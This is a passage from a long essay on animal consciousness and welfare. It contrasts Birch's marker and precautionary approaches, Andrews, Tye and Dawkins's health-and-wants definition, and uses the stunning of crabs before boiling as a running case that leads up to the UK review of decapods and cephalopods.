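Evidence from trace conditioning and reversal learning counts against an objection critics might raise, that consciousness helps only with reporting what we perceive. If the objection is right, animals that cannot talk would show no cluster. Birch acknowledges that researchers still have to establish exactly which forms of trace conditioning and reversal learning need awareness.

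A sceptic could also explain the effects of masking without appealing to consciousness. Masking may weaken a signal in the brain, and a weak signal may disrupt difficult tasks before easy ones. The whole cluster would then disappear at once in a bee that had never been conscious. To answer this, experimenters would need easy and difficult versions both of tasks that require awareness in humans and of tasks that don't. They would then have to show that masking disrupts the tasks that require awareness, even the easy ones.

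Failure to find the cluster would also be hard to interpret. Birch compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease, which are evidence of the disease but don't define it, and a patient can be ill without the usual symptoms. *Can a marker approach exclude?* distinguishes knowing which animals are conscious from knowing which are not, and describes substantial disagreement about whether signs of consciousness can tell us which are not. Birch avoids Tye's problem with defeaters because he says only that the evidence that a severed spinal cord is conscious is weak, so he doesn't have to explain why it is not conscious.

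The cluster's biggest limitation for ethics is that it concerns perception. It could show that a bee consciously smells a flower without showing that anything feels good or bad to the bee. DeGrazia's indifferent robot could in principle pass all of these tests. Advocates of animal welfare would therefore need something similar for pain and pleasure, such as evidence about which reactions to harm are possible in people only when they feel it.

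Carruthers thinks it is misguided to ask which animals are conscious, because there may be no fact to find. He accepts global workspace theory and believes it fully explains human consciousness, with no further inner quality left over. Other animals have systems that resemble the human workspace in some ways and differ in others. He argues that if we knew everything about how a bee's brain works, calling the bee conscious or unconscious would add only a label. He thinks researchers should instead ask how animal minds work and how much such minds matter morally. Birch does not find Carruthers's case strong, and anyone who thinks that a crab either feels its burns or does not will resist it. The conclusion also depends on a complete explanation of human consciousness, which few theorists believe they have.

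### Starting from the assumption that all animals are conscious

Kristin Andrews agrees with Birch that nobody can avoid theory, but draws a different lesson. In a 2024 paper that she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*, she observes that *C. elegans* shows many of the markers that researchers use as evidence of consciousness. Researchers can therefore accept that the worm is conscious, drop the markers it shows, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews chooses the last option. She thinks that deciding which animals are conscious requires a secure theory of consciousness, and that nobody will get one by studying humans alone.

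Andrews compares the problem to the search for life on other planets, according to Closer To Truth. Biologists know of only one origin of life, so they cannot easily tell which features of life on Earth are essential and which are accidents. Someone who studies only human consciousness likewise cannot tell whether a cortex is essential to consciousness or merely how humans produce it. Andrews suggests that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and ask in what ways they are. By comparing worms, bees and octopuses, they might learn what consciousness requires and eventually build reliable tests. Andrews says elsewhere that they might then find that some species are not conscious.

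Few of her colleagues accept the assumption. Bayne and colleagues (2024) remark that it would cover even Placozoa, flat sea animals a few millimetres across that have no nerve cells, and that few people would want to go that far. Andrews can reply that scientists often adopt working assumptions without believing them. But it is hard to see how research that starts from this one could lead anyone to conclude that an animal is not conscious. If scientists interpret whatever a worm does as a form of experience, they will not discover that it has none. They would need evidence that could count against the assumption, and Andrews has rejected using markers to provide it.

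Tye's rule gives us a reason to think that a particular animal is conscious, based on how it behaves. Andrews's argument is for investigating all animals as if they were conscious, which is not evidence that any of them is. Adopting her assumption would therefore give a seafood processor no new reason to stun crabs.

### Newton's rule and the crab case

A crab processor following Tye would ask whether crabs react to harm as people in pain do. The experiments on trade-offs, wariness and guarded wounds suggest that they do, since pain causes such behaviour in humans. The experiments mostly used electric shocks, and some used hermit crabs, which people don't usually boil. But the species are related, and nothing suggests that crabs would feel shocks but not heat. Tye doesn't think the crab's small and unfamiliar nervous system defeats this inference, so the processor should prefer the hypothesis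 that crabs feel pain.

If that hypothesis is true, the harm of boiling the crabs without stunning them is five times the cost of stunning, so the processor should stun them. Porphyry's principle would go further. Most people eat crab for pleasure, and on Tye's view it is unjust to kill sentient animals for pleasure, even painlessly.

A processor who followed Morgan's canon could conclude from the same experiments that the crabs' behaviour requires only a circuit that weighs one signal against another. On that view, stunning wastes 10,000 units. The processor cannot determine from the experiments alone which principle to use, and because crabs are so distantly related to us, Tye can rely less on shared ancestry than he could with a dog.

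The processor may also want to know how confident to be in the pain hypothesis, since someone who prefers it might think it slightly more likely than not, or nearly certain. At 1 unit per crab, this may not matter much. If stunning cost 4 units per crab, the total would be 40,000 units, and a processor who thought the two hypotheses almost equally likely might hesitate where a confident one would not. Newton's rule favours the pain hypothesis in both cases, but it does not determine how much the processor should spend on preventing pain.

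## Dawkins: measuring welfare without settling who is conscious

Tye thinks crabs' behaviour entitles us to believe they feel pain, but Marian Stamp Dawkins thinks nobody can yet draw that conclusion safely, and that people who want to improve animals' lives don't need to. She is a professor of animal behaviour at Oxford and has spent much of her career studying chickens on commercial farms. She wants researchers to ask whether an animal is healthy and whether it has what it wants, because even someone who doubts that animals feel anything can check the answers.

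### From feelings to health and wants

Dawkins used to define welfare by what animals feel. The blog post *Marian Stamp Dawkins on Animal Suffering* (2004) reproduces the opening of her article *From an animal's point of view* (Dawkins, 1990), in which she insists that animal welfare "involves the subjective feelings of animals". She proposed in the article that how much an animal will do or give up to reach or escape a situation shows how it feels about it. If it keeps working for something as the work gets harder, its demand is what economists call inelastic, and she thought that withholding such a thing would very likely make the animal suffer.

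In her 1993 book *Through Our Eyes Only?*, Dawkins applied similar reasoning to consciousness itself. According to India Environment Portal's *A case for the conscious chicken* (1995), she argued that a dull chicken could be as conscious as a clever chimpanzee, because what mattered was that the animal cared what state the world was in and would work to get the one it preferred.

In *Who Needs Consciousness?*, Dawkins (2001) admits that she had mistakenly treated choice as a sign of consciousness. She gives the example of dodder, a parasitic plant that feeds by coiling round other plants. When a researcher tied dodder shoots to well-nourished and poorly nourished hawthorn bushes, the shoots tended to coil round the well-nourished bushes and grow away from the others, before they had taken any food from either. Anyone who thinks that choosing requires consciousness would have to say that dodder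 is conscious.

Dawkins found a partial solution in the work of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. Natural selection can build in a fixed response, such as growing towards light, but an animal has to learn that pressing a particular lever is good, by repeating whatever brought a reward. Dawkins thought such learned, arbitrary actions were slightly better grounds than choice alone for comparing an animal's experiences with ours.

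Dawkins kept using choice experiments but no longer needed them to reveal feelings. *A user's guide to animal welfare science* (Dawkins, 2005) recommends her two questions as a way to make sense of the many competing measures of welfare. *The science of animal suffering* (Dawkins, 2008) argues that the answers define welfare, so researchers should use them to check every other measure. In *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, Dawkins (2017) describes her earlier belief that feelings are the key to welfare as "a view I now think was mistaken".

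### The argument for leaving consciousness out

Her reasons fit together roughly like this:

1. Nobody can yet test whether an animal has conscious experiences.
2. Welfare scientists need claims that they can test now, because people are already deciding how animals on farms and in zoos and laboratories will live.
3. If welfare scientists rely on weak claims about feelings, people who are not already concerned about animals will stop listening.
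4. Researchers can test whether an animal is healthy and has what it wants without assuming that it feels anything.
5. So welfare scientists should define welfare by health and wants, and leave open whether the animal is conscious.

Dawkins often supports the first premise with the "hard problem", the question of how brain activity gives rise to experience at all. In *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?*, Birch (2022) finds this unpersuasive, because if we had to solve the hard problem before attributing consciousness to anyone, we could not attribute it to other people. He is not persuaded by the disagreement between theories of consciousness either, because scientists also disagree about what health and preferences are.

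Birch thinks Dawkins has a better argument in the evidence that people can react emotionally without being aware of it. If so, a welfare scientist who sees a defensive reaction in a hen cannot be sure that it reflects a feeling. The human evidence is mixed. Some people with blindsight can guess the emotional expression on a face they cannot consciously see. In one study they could also report what feeling the face gave them, so the emotion may have been conscious even though the sight of the face was not. In another study, volunteers told to use their feelings to judge faces they had not noticed did no better than others, but only 4 of the 19 said they had tried to. Birch argues that unconscious emotion only has to be a credible possibility to raise this doubt about animals, and that it is credible.

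The third premise is a prediction about what persuades people. The biologist Marc Bekoff, who thinks almost everyone already accepts that animals are sentient, calls Dawkins's insistence on doubt "Dawkins' Dangerous Idea". Dawkins replies, in lecture slides also titled *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, that claiming certainty is more dangerous, because sceptics will conclude that welfare scientists either don't understand the problem or don't care about evidence.

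But Dawkins's own account of the past half-century gives Bekoff some support. She says that concern for animals' capacity to suffer has had a major effect on public opinion, voluntary codes and legislation around the world. Arguments from suffering have therefore persuaded many people, and Dawkins is worried about those they have not reached, such as people who struggle to feed their own families. A different argument would plausibly work better on them, but that does not mean welfare scientists should stop using arguments from suffering.

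### Why a healthy animal can still be badly off

Health is the less controversial criterion. A lame cow or a hen with peck wounds is in poor condition whatever she feels, and researchers can measure such problems on a large scale. In a 2012 talk, *What Do Animals Want?*, Dawkins describes persuading poultry companies to keep about 2.7 million broilers, chickens raised for meat, at five different densities. Except at the highest densities, crowding had less effect on lameness and deaths than the quality of the litter and air. Campaigners who assumed that space was the main problem might have pushed for the wrong reform.

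Dawkins uses the example of a caged migratory bird to show that good health is not enough for good welfare. The bird has plenty of food, no predators, and a better chance of survival than it would have in the wild, yet in the migration season it spends hours fluttering against the bars. Judged by health alone, its welfare is good, at least until stress or injury damages its health, but few people who watched it would agree.

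Dawkins explains the mismatch by evolution. An animal that looked for food only when it was starving, or ran away only once a predator had caught it, would not live long, so natural selection has given animals motives that start working well before they are in danger. In the wild, a bird that was eager to leave before the weather turned would have survived better than one that delayed. Captive animals keep such motives even though the danger is gone. Plants can't move from place to place, so they have much less use for these motives, which is why she thinks a definition of animal welfare should include what animals want.

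Wants are not enough on their own either, since animals, like people, sometimes choose what is bad for them. Dawkins observes that children never want to go to the dentist. The birds that farmers keep to breed broilers are a harder case. They become obese if they eat as much as they like, so farmers ration their food, which leaves them hungry for much of their lives. Dawkins's definition of good welfare requires both that animals are healthy and that they have what they want, so these birds do badly whether or not farmers ration their food, but the definition contains no rule for deciding which is worse.

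### Finding out what an animal wants

The simplest method is a choice test, in which researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which it takes. Dawkins used such tests early in her career to find out whether hens in battery cages wanted more space. They did, but having somewhere to scratch mattered more to them.

A choice test shows only which of the available options an animal prefers. The hen might dislike both cages, or barely care which one she gets. Her previous experience and the details of the test can also affect her choice. Researchers decide what to offer, and the paper *What do animals want* points out that their theories of motivation limit the options. A test can therefore miss something an animal wants because nobody thought to include it.

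Researchers can measure how much an animal wants something by making it work to get it. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough did this with 16 farm-raised mink in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*. Each mink lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven extra compartments. One contained a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, and others contained a second nest, toys, a tunnel, a raised platform or a daily supply of new objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space by itself. The researchers weighted the doors, increasing the load in steps from zero to 1.25 kilograms, with seven days at each level.

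The mink valued the pool most on all four of the researchers' measures, including the greatest weight they would push and how little their visits declined as the weight increased. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, they pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay nest, the second most popular compartment.

The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the mink's urine by 50 per cent when they had no food and by 34 per cent when they could not reach the pool. Blocking the nest or the empty compartment had no such effect. Mason and her colleagues concluded that caging probably frustrates mink, mainly by preventing them from swimming. Defenders of fur farming had argued that the animals' excellent health and breeding showed that they were adapted to cages.

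The result shows that more than 70 generations of breeding in captivity had not removed the mink's motivation to use water. It is less clear how a mink that has never seen a pool fares without one, because all of these mink had experience of a pool. Mink that were more active when shut out of the pool also produced more cortisol, so some of the rise may reflect activity instead of frustration.

Researchers can also measure how hard an animal tries to avoid something. In the 1980s, Australian researchers were considering electro-immobilisation, which uses pulses of low-voltage current to keep a sheep still during shearing. In *Aversion of Sheep to Electro-Immobilization and Physical Restraint*, Rushen (1986) drove 36 sheep down a narrow passage. At the end, some received the current, some were held still in a machine, some were restrained with the electrodes attached but no current, and some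 ran through freely. On later runs, he timed how long the sheep took to go down the passage and how long handlers had to push them. All forms of restraint made sheep reluctant to return, but after repeated treatments those that had received the current were the slowest and needed the most pushing.

Comparison with the sheep that had electrodes but no current shows that the current was worse than the handling that went with it. But a second experiment suggests that the current was only modestly worse than ordinary shearing. Rushen and Congdon (1986) let 12 sheep choose 12 times each between two arms of a Y-shaped passage, one leading to the current and the other to partial shearing. The sheep chose shearing 90 times and the current 54 times, and three sheep chose each equally often. Shearing is itself among the more stressful things that routinely happen to sheep, so a slight preference for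 it does not show that the current was mild.

Rats can show that they want relief from an injury. Colpaert and colleagues (2001), in *Opiate self-administration as a measure of chronic nociceptive pain in arthritic rats*, found that rats with arthritis drank more of a solution containing fentanyl, a strong painkiller, than healthy rats did. Rats may also drink opioids for pleasure, so the researchers gave some arthritic rats an anti-inflammatory drug. Those rats drank less fentanyl, which suggests that they had been drinking it for relief and not just for pleasure.

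A review of such experiments, *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, explains that rodents usually prefer a sweet drink to one containing a painkiller, but take more of the painkiller when they have inflammation. They did not take more fentanyl when they had nerve damage, which opioids treat less well. These results are what one would expect if the animals were learning which drink helped. In 2024, however, Barattini, Gilpin and Pahng found in *Chronic inflammatory pain reduces fentanyl intake during early acquisition of fentanyl self-administration* that rats with inflammation at first took less fentanyl than other rats. They describe the research on pain and opioid use as inconsistent.

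All these methods show what an animal wants at the time of the test. Cognitive bias tests, which Bateson and colleagues adapted to study shaken honeybees, can show the longer-term effects of an animal's living conditions. In several studies, animals that had been living in conditions they disliked were more likely to react to an ambiguous signal as if it meant something unpleasant.

Dawkins values this test because it measures the effects of an environment after the animal has left it. She objects to calling the results "optimism" and "pessimism", which suggest conscious moods. She thinks the test is no better evidence of consciousness than a choice test, but this isn't a weakness for her purposes, since she only needs to know whether the animal's surroundings suited it.

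### Telling good excitement from bad

Stress hormones in a blood sample don't reliably show whether an animal is faring well or badly. Corticosteroids, the family of hormones that includes cortisol, rise when an animal flees a predator and also when it hunts, mates or expects food. A racing heart is similarly ambiguous. These changes prepare the body for action, and an animal needs much the same preparation for hunting as for fleeing.

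Dawkins resolves the ambiguity by asking what the animal wants. A rise in hormone levels is probably a sign of poor welfare if it happens in a place the animal struggles to leave, but probably not if it happens in a place the animal will work to enter. The rise in the mink's cortisol is informative because the researchers already knew from the weighted doors that the mink wanted the pool.

Dawkins judges "natural behaviour" by the same two questions, whether it keeps animals healthy and whether they want it. Natural behaviour is not always good for welfare, though many people think that animals live well when they can do what they would do in the wild. Being chased by a predator is natural, but animals are not known to want it. Digging is natural for gerbils, yet gerbils given ready-made tunnels dug less, which suggests that they wanted the tunnels more than the digging. Even behaviour that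 looks disturbed may do an animal some good. Stabled horses that repeatedly bite wooden doors tend to have fewer stomach ulcers, possibly because biting produces saliva that neutralises acid, whereas sows that bite the bars of their stalls can rub their mouths until they bleed. The two questions help researchers to tell these cases apart.

The strongest practical argument for Dawkins's approach is that a farmer who wants to know whether to give pigs straw or toys can get an answer that both a campaigner and a sceptic can accept. The approach can also show kind people when they are wrong to assume that animals like what humans would like.

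### Doubt in her recent work

Dawkins returned to the question of consciousness in *Who is Conscious?* (2025), a book about how to judge the evidence for it in animals. In a 2026 interview for the website Rorotoko, she says she wrote the book because she was annoyed by how certain people now sound about what animals feel. She distinguishes questioning a claim from disagreeing with it, and does not argue that any animal lacks consciousness.

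One of Dawkins's main reasons for caution is that computers, she argues, already meet, or will soon meet, most of the criteria people have proposed for animal consciousness, including making trade-offs between motives. She thinks this should act as a "sanity check" on hasty conclusions about animals. One could instead take more seriously the possibility that machines that pass these tests are conscious. But anyone who thinks present computers feel nothing must either find a relevant difference between a computer and a bee or accept that passing the tests proves little.

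In her Rorotoko interview, Dawkins says she accepts that dogs are conscious, believes it is wrong to harm them and supports laws to protect them, though she holds that science does not know for certain whether they are conscious. She thinks this doubt may even benefit animals, because evidence that survives hard questioning is more likely to persuade the unconvinced.

Dawkins also says in the interview that what people choose to eat and wear, and whether some animals deserve better treatment than others, depend on their views about which animals are conscious. This is harder to reconcile with her definition of welfare, which leaves consciousness out. That definition may suit a scientist comparing two kinds of henhouse, but by her own account someone deciding whether to eat crab needs a view on whether crabs are conscious.

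### Why welfare matters

Birch makes a similar point. He considers animal welfare science a "mandated science", one that society expects to inform policy and improve animals' lives. "Welfare" must therefore refer to something that deserves high ethical priority, a requirement he calls normative aptness. He argues that health and wants do not meet this requirement, because states an animal does not experience matter far less than those it does, or not at all. A paramecium can be healthy or unhealthy, and it swims away from acid. If it feels nothing, ignoring its aversion to acid is at worst a minor failing.

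Birch thinks each kind of definition has a drawback. If welfare scientists define welfare partly by feelings, the word refers to something that matters, but they cannot yet confirm that their measures track it. Dawkins's definition lets them check their measures with confidence, but what they measure may have little moral importance.

Birch recommends against the compromise of using two terms, "functional welfare" for what Dawkins measures and "experienced welfare" for how the animal feels. His reason is that scientists once divided the concept of consciousness in a similar way. In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, or experience, from "access consciousness", the availability of information for reasoning and action. Scientists then made progress on access, but Birch thinks that many came to leave experience for others to study. He fears that welfare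 scientists would likewise study functional welfare and assume that experienced welfare went with it. He tentatively recommends keeping a single concept that includes feelings and working on better ways to detect them.

Dawkins can answer that we can see the caged bird's welfare is poor without knowing whether it consciously feels distress, so a good definition of welfare should not make that judgment depend on whether it does. But we would probably be less confident if we really set aside the bird's feelings. Imagine a mechanical bird, programmed to fly south every autumn, that flutters against the bars in exactly the same way. It cannot do what it is trying to do, but few people would feel sorry for it. The real bird's poor welfare seems obvious partly because most of us already believe that birds can suffer.

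How much this matters depends on the animal. Most people believe that pigs can suffer, so if pigs work hard to reach straw, it is reasonable to think that straw makes their lives feel better. Health and wants are then a good basis for decisions, even for someone who thinks that feelings are what count. But whether crabs feel anything is disputed, and a method that leaves out that question cannot help to answer it.

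### Who counts

Even if the two criteria correctly identify what is good for an animal, they do not determine whether the animal matters morally. Lame broilers, for example, learn to choose the colour of feed that contains a painkiller, while healthy ones show no preference. Dawkins argues that such a preference, which many people would take as proof of pain, could be learned without consciousness. She imagines a vehicle that selects whichever lubricant has given it the lowest fuel consumption in the past, and so learns to prefer one.

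Dawkins uses the vehicle to show that choosing a painkiller does not prove that an animal is in pain. But the vehicle also appears to have welfare by her definition, because it can be in good or bad repair and, in the behavioural sense, it wants a particular lubricant. This is a problem for the definition, since nobody thinks the owner would wrong the vehicle by using a cheaper brand. The rule about learned, arbitrary actions excludes dodder but not the vehicle, because the vehicle learns.

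Dawkins could limit her definition of welfare to animals, but then she would need a reason to treat them differently from machines, and the usual reason is that animals may be conscious. The limit also would not help with the worm *C. elegans*, an animal that can be healthy or sick and that approaches some things and avoids others. If that amounts to wanting, the worm has good and bad welfare, but we still don't know whether we should care. Some philosophers hold that having desires is enough for moral status, but Dawkins does not rely on that view.

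Dawkins replies that she never meant to settle who matters. She writes that her approach only adds to the arguments for taking animals' welfare seriously, and does not replace the ethical view that animals are conscious beings worthy of consideration for their own sake. Most of the added arguments concern human interests. Healthy animals need less medication, provide safer food and die less often before a farmer can sell them. In her slides she calls her approach the best basis for the ethical treatment of animals, but explains that by "best" she means most likely to succeed.

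This is a fair answer to the charge that she ignores suffering. But it protects animals only when their interests coincide with people's, which happens more often for health than for wants. Farmers lose money when chickens go lame, but a mink farmer whose animals are healthy and breeding well has no obvious gain from giving them a pool. Anyone arguing for the pool has to say that frustration matters for the mink's own sake, which is hard to explain without mentioning how frustration feels.

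### Health, wants and the crab case

A seafood processor who used Dawkins's criteria would begin with health. Every method kills the crabs, so the processor would compare how much damage each one does while a crab is still responsive. Boiling a responsive crab injures it severely before it dies, and an effective stun would shorten or eliminate the time it spends injured and responsive.

To find out what crabs want, researchers could adapt the experiments on sheep and mink. They might warm one part of a tank to a survivable temperature and see whether the crabs avoid that part later. They could then test how strongly the crabs avoid the heat, for example by making them cross bright light or give up food to stay away from it. Shore crabs already learn to avoid a shelter in which they receive shocks, so they would probably avoid harmful heat too.

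The processor should test the stunning equipment in the same way, because electrical stunning also involves a shock. If the current took several seconds to work, crabs might avoid it as strongly as they avoid hot water, and stunning would be no better from their point of view. Tye's rule gives the processor a reason to believe that crabs feel pain, but Dawkins's tests, unlike the rule, also help it choose between two machines.

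Suppose they show that crabs strongly avoid heat and barely react to a good stunner. Stunning is then better for the crabs, and Dawkins would next look for benefits to people. If stunning improved the meat enough to add 0.4 units to the value of each crab, its net cost would fall from 10,000 units to 6,000. If the improvement were worth more than 1 unit per crab, stunning would pay for itself, and the processor would have a reason to do it whatever it believed about what crabs feel. At 0.4 units, the processor still has to decide whether to spend 6,000 units on animals that may feel nothing, and further experiments on what crabs want will not settle that.

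## Birch: precautions in proportion to the risk

Even if we know that crabs avoid hot water but not whether it hurts them, we still have to decide how much to spend on sparing them. Birch thinks people can decide this sensibly before the scientific question is settled. In 2017 he proposed a rule for deciding which animals the law should protect. He then led a review that helped to bring crabs and octopuses under British animal welfare law, and in 2024 he published a more general method that gives ordinary citizens a large part in the decision.

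### A precautionary principle for animal welfare

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, the United Nations stated that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Birch adapts this principle to animals. If a practice threatens them with serious harm, uncertainty about whether they are sentient is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it.

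Critics call precautionary principles too vague to guide anyone, so Birch divides his into a rule about evidence and a rule about action, an idea he takes from the philosopher Stephen John. The rule about evidence sets a deliberately low bar. For example, if there are signs that neonicotinoid pesticides make bee colonies collapse, regulators should want some evidence before they restrict the pesticides, but many more colonies may collapse if they wait for overwhelming evidence. Once the evidence clears the bar, the rule about action applies, and regulators stop asking whether the harm is worth preventing and look for the most cost-effective way to prevent it.

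Birch reserves this treatment for very bad outcomes. Animal pain can qualify because policies affect so many animals, even if one animal's pain may not seem bad enough. When he wrote, laboratories in the European Union alone were using about 11.5 million vertebrates a year, so a law that wrongly left out some kinds of animal could allow avoidable pain in millions of them.

Birch rejects the more cautious rule of presuming that every animal is sentient until someone proves otherwise. He finds it hard to see what could prove that an animal feels nothing, so under this rule research would make almost no difference to the law. The law would also cover nematode worms and fruit flies, which would obstruct a good deal of biomedical research. He would accept that obstacle if the evidence pointed to sentience in these animals, but not on a presumption alone.

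He proposes two rules instead:

- BAR, for the evidential bar: an order of animals qualifies for protection if sound experiments, with statistically significant results, have found one or more credible indicators of sentience in any of its species.
- ACT, for the action: lawmakers should aim to bring every animal that qualifies under BAR within the scope of animal protection law.

An order is a fairly broad biological group. Octopuses form an order of about 300 species, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters, crayfish and prawns, form an order of about 15,000.

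### Why one indicator and a whole order

Birch requires only one indicator of sentience but is strict about what counts. The animal's brain has to combine information about harm with other information and use the result to make flexible decisions, as a hermit crab does when it weighs a shock against the quality of its shell. Having nociceptors or flinching is not enough. Good evidence of even one such indicator is hard to get for an animal whose sentience is disputed. If regulators then ask for a second, they may cause the long delay that a precautionary principle should prevent.

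Using the order as the unit of protection is a compromise. Researchers have studied only a handful of the 15,000 species of decapod and cannot test them all, so a rule that protected one species at a time would leave nearly all of them out. But if evidence from one species covered its whole class, results from crabs would also protect krill, which are much more distantly related to crabs than other decapods are. If protection applies to orders, scientists can study one representative species in each. Commentators pointed out that biologists now classify animals by ancestry and regard ranks such as the order as artificial. *Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch, 2017), his reply to them, accepts this but defends the order as a familiar and suitably broad category for lawmakers.

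Birch keeps the usual standards for experiments and applies caution afterwards, when people infer sentience from a single indicator and generalize from a single species to its whole order. A critic could object that most of the doubt lies in those inferences. Birch can agree, because lawmakers can protect crabs as a precaution without claiming that crabs feel anything.

### Objections from the laboratories

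Birch tests his rules on a dispute that began in 2005, when a panel of the EU's food safety agency recommended protecting decapods used in experiments. The panel relied mainly on the studies in which morphine reduced crabs' responses to shock. A 2008 draft of the EU's directive on animal experiments included decapods, but biomedical researchers objected, especially in Britain. The final directive, adopted in 2010, covered octopuses, squid and their relatives but not decapods. By then Elwood and Appel had published the hermit crab experiments, which are better evidence than the morphine studies.

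British bioscience organisations argued that regulation would add paperwork without improving welfare, since scientists already treat their animals well. Birch replies that this would be an argument against regulating any animal experiment. Society does not rely on trust alone to protect mice. Oversight may matter more for animals that people assume feel nothing, because a researcher may see no reason to anaesthetise a crab before removing its leg.

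The organisations also warned that European science would lose ground to competitors elsewhere. Birch thinks this is a reason to keep reporting simple, because rules that drove researchers abroad would protect no animals. But he thinks it no more justifies leaving decapods out than fear of foreign competition justifies doing nothing about carbon emissions.

Birch worries most about the objection that protecting decapods would remove an incentive to replace vertebrates with animals that are less likely to suffer. For example, researchers can use decapods instead of fish to test whether a chemical harms sea life, and they have a reason to switch if decapods are exempt from regulation. Birch suggests keeping the incentive by regulating decapods more lightly than fish. This is sensible, but he would match the amount of oversight to the degree of sentience, and he admits that it is unclear how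 to estimate degrees of sentience or whether anyone can compare them at all. Lighter regulation also gives decapods less protection, so the more regulators do to answer this objection, the stronger the complaint that the rules are only paperwork.

### What commentators changed

Several commentators on Birch's proposal wanted more than one indicator, so that protection would not depend on a single type of experiment that might prove flawed. Birch partly agreed. He thought that where scientists dispute the evidence, or have found one indicator but not two, governments may pay for urgent research and reconsider soon instead of protecting the animals immediately. If nothing significant turns up, they should lean towards protection. He also allowed inference from kinship. If there is good evidence of sentience in both carp and salmon, their common ancestor was probably sentient, so the law can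 also cover related orders that nobody has tested.

Birch refused to admit anecdotes, even from several reliable observers. His reason is more political than scientific. People who study animals for their own interest can learn a lot from anecdotes, but when a law is at stake, each side distrusts the other's witnesses. The 2005 panel had overstated the evidence that decapods feel pain, and the bioscience organisations replied that "extensive studies" had found nothing, though no extensive studies had been done. Birch wants a standard that both sides can accept in advance. He would keep to it even if scientists adopted a stricter test of statistical significance that Elwood's results would fail. Someone would then have to repeat the experiments with more crabs.

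The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Zoltan Dienes suggested using Bayesian statistics to judge the evidence. A significance test shows whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect. When the result is not significant, there may be no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. A Bayesian analysis compares how well the data fit each possibility, so it can also support the conclusion that an indicator is absent. This would help with cases like the shrimps that did not rub their antennae after contact with an irritant. Under BAR, such a result has no weight, however large the experiment. But a Bayesian analysis requires researchers to specify how large an effect they expect, and those with different expectations can draw different conclusions from the same data.

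### The review of crabs and octopuses

In 2021 the British government was preparing a law on animal sentience and commissioned a review of the evidence on decapods and on cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Birch led the team, which examined more than 300 studies. The team adapted a list that the Institute of Medical Ethics had drawn up in 1991 for vertebrates, and arrived at eight criteria:

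1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or chemicals in its own body change how it responds to harm.
5. It trades off harm against reward.
6. It protects injured parts of its body in a flexible way, for example by guarding or rubbing them.
7. It learns new ways of avoiding harm, beyond becoming used to it or more sensitive to it.
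8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers.

Birch explains that the team graded its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from very low to very high, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate claims. "Low confidence" meant that the evidence was thin, poor or evenly balanced, not that an ability was probably absent.

The team reported with high confidence that octopuses meet at least seven of the eight criteria. Part of the evidence came from Robyn Crook's experiment on pygmy octopuses, which could choose between three chambers with different patterns on the walls. When Crook injected acetic acid into an octopus's arm, the animal scraped at the skin there and later avoided the chamber where this had happened, even if it had liked that chamber before. A local anaesthetic stopped the scraping, and injured octopuses came to prefer the chamber where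 they had received it. The octopuses must have been keeping track of which places were good or bad for them, because they changed where they chose to go, whereas simple conditioning might instead have made them scrape at the sight of the walls. They could still do this without feeling anything, and the groups had only seven or eight animals each.

The evidence was weaker for squid and cuttlefish, and weaker still for nautiluses, which are more distant relatives of the octopus. It also varied among decapods. The team found fairly good evidence for the suborder that contains most decapod species, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps. True crabs are good at learning by association, and decapods generally have brain centres for learning and memory. The coconut crab can weigh four kilograms but has a brain of about three cubic millimetres, and each of its two centres contains roughly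 250,000 neurons. The other suborder includes the whiteleg shrimp, which is often sold as king prawn and is one of the most heavily farmed animals in the world. Its learning centres are tiny, and hardly anyone has tested it for sentience.

The government wanted a single rule that every department could follow. The team could have recommended protecting decapods only in the better-studied suborder, but few people outside biology have heard of either suborder, so it recommended including all decapods and all cephalopods. The government agreed and amended its bill.

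### British law on boiling crabs

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires policy-makers to pay all due regard to the welfare of decapods and cephalopods. It does not directly regulate how cooks kill lobsters. The team had also recommended banning live boiling without prior stunning, as Switzerland and New Zealand have done, but the Act did not include a ban.

English regulations from 2015 forbade people to cause animals, including invertebrates, avoidable pain when killing them. In 2024, Birch thought that boiling a crab alive was therefore arguably illegal in Britain, but that prosecutors were unlikely to bring a case because the law was so ambiguous. He wanted explicit protection. He also noted that people could order a live lobster online and kill it however they liked, whereas anyone who slaughters animals in an English slaughterhouse needs a certificate of competence.

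### Sentience candidates

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch uses the case of Kate Bainbridge to show that the problem extends beyond animals. At 26 she developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Clinicians presumed she was unconscious and did not explain what they were doing. When she recovered, she reported that having her airway suctioned had been painful and frightening. Birch concludes that nobody should presume a being feels nothing when it could realistically feel something.

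Much then depends on what "realistically" means. Scientists disagree about which brain mechanisms sentience requires, but Birch thinks they could agree on a range of views that deserve serious attention. The range runs from the view that sentience requires brain structures found only in primates to the view that it requires only a midbrain, or something that does a similar job. Birch leaves out the view that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose language through brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. He also leaves out the view that a spinal cord is enough. He does not claim to be certain that either view is false, but he thinks neither has enough support to influence decisions with serious consequences.

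An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence meets two conditions. It has to show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it has to be detailed enough for people to identify threats to the animal's welfare and design precautions against them. An animal that falls short is an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions and further research could plausibly make it a candidate. In 2024 Birch classified the main groups like this:

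| Classification | Groups |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | Adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps; adult insects |
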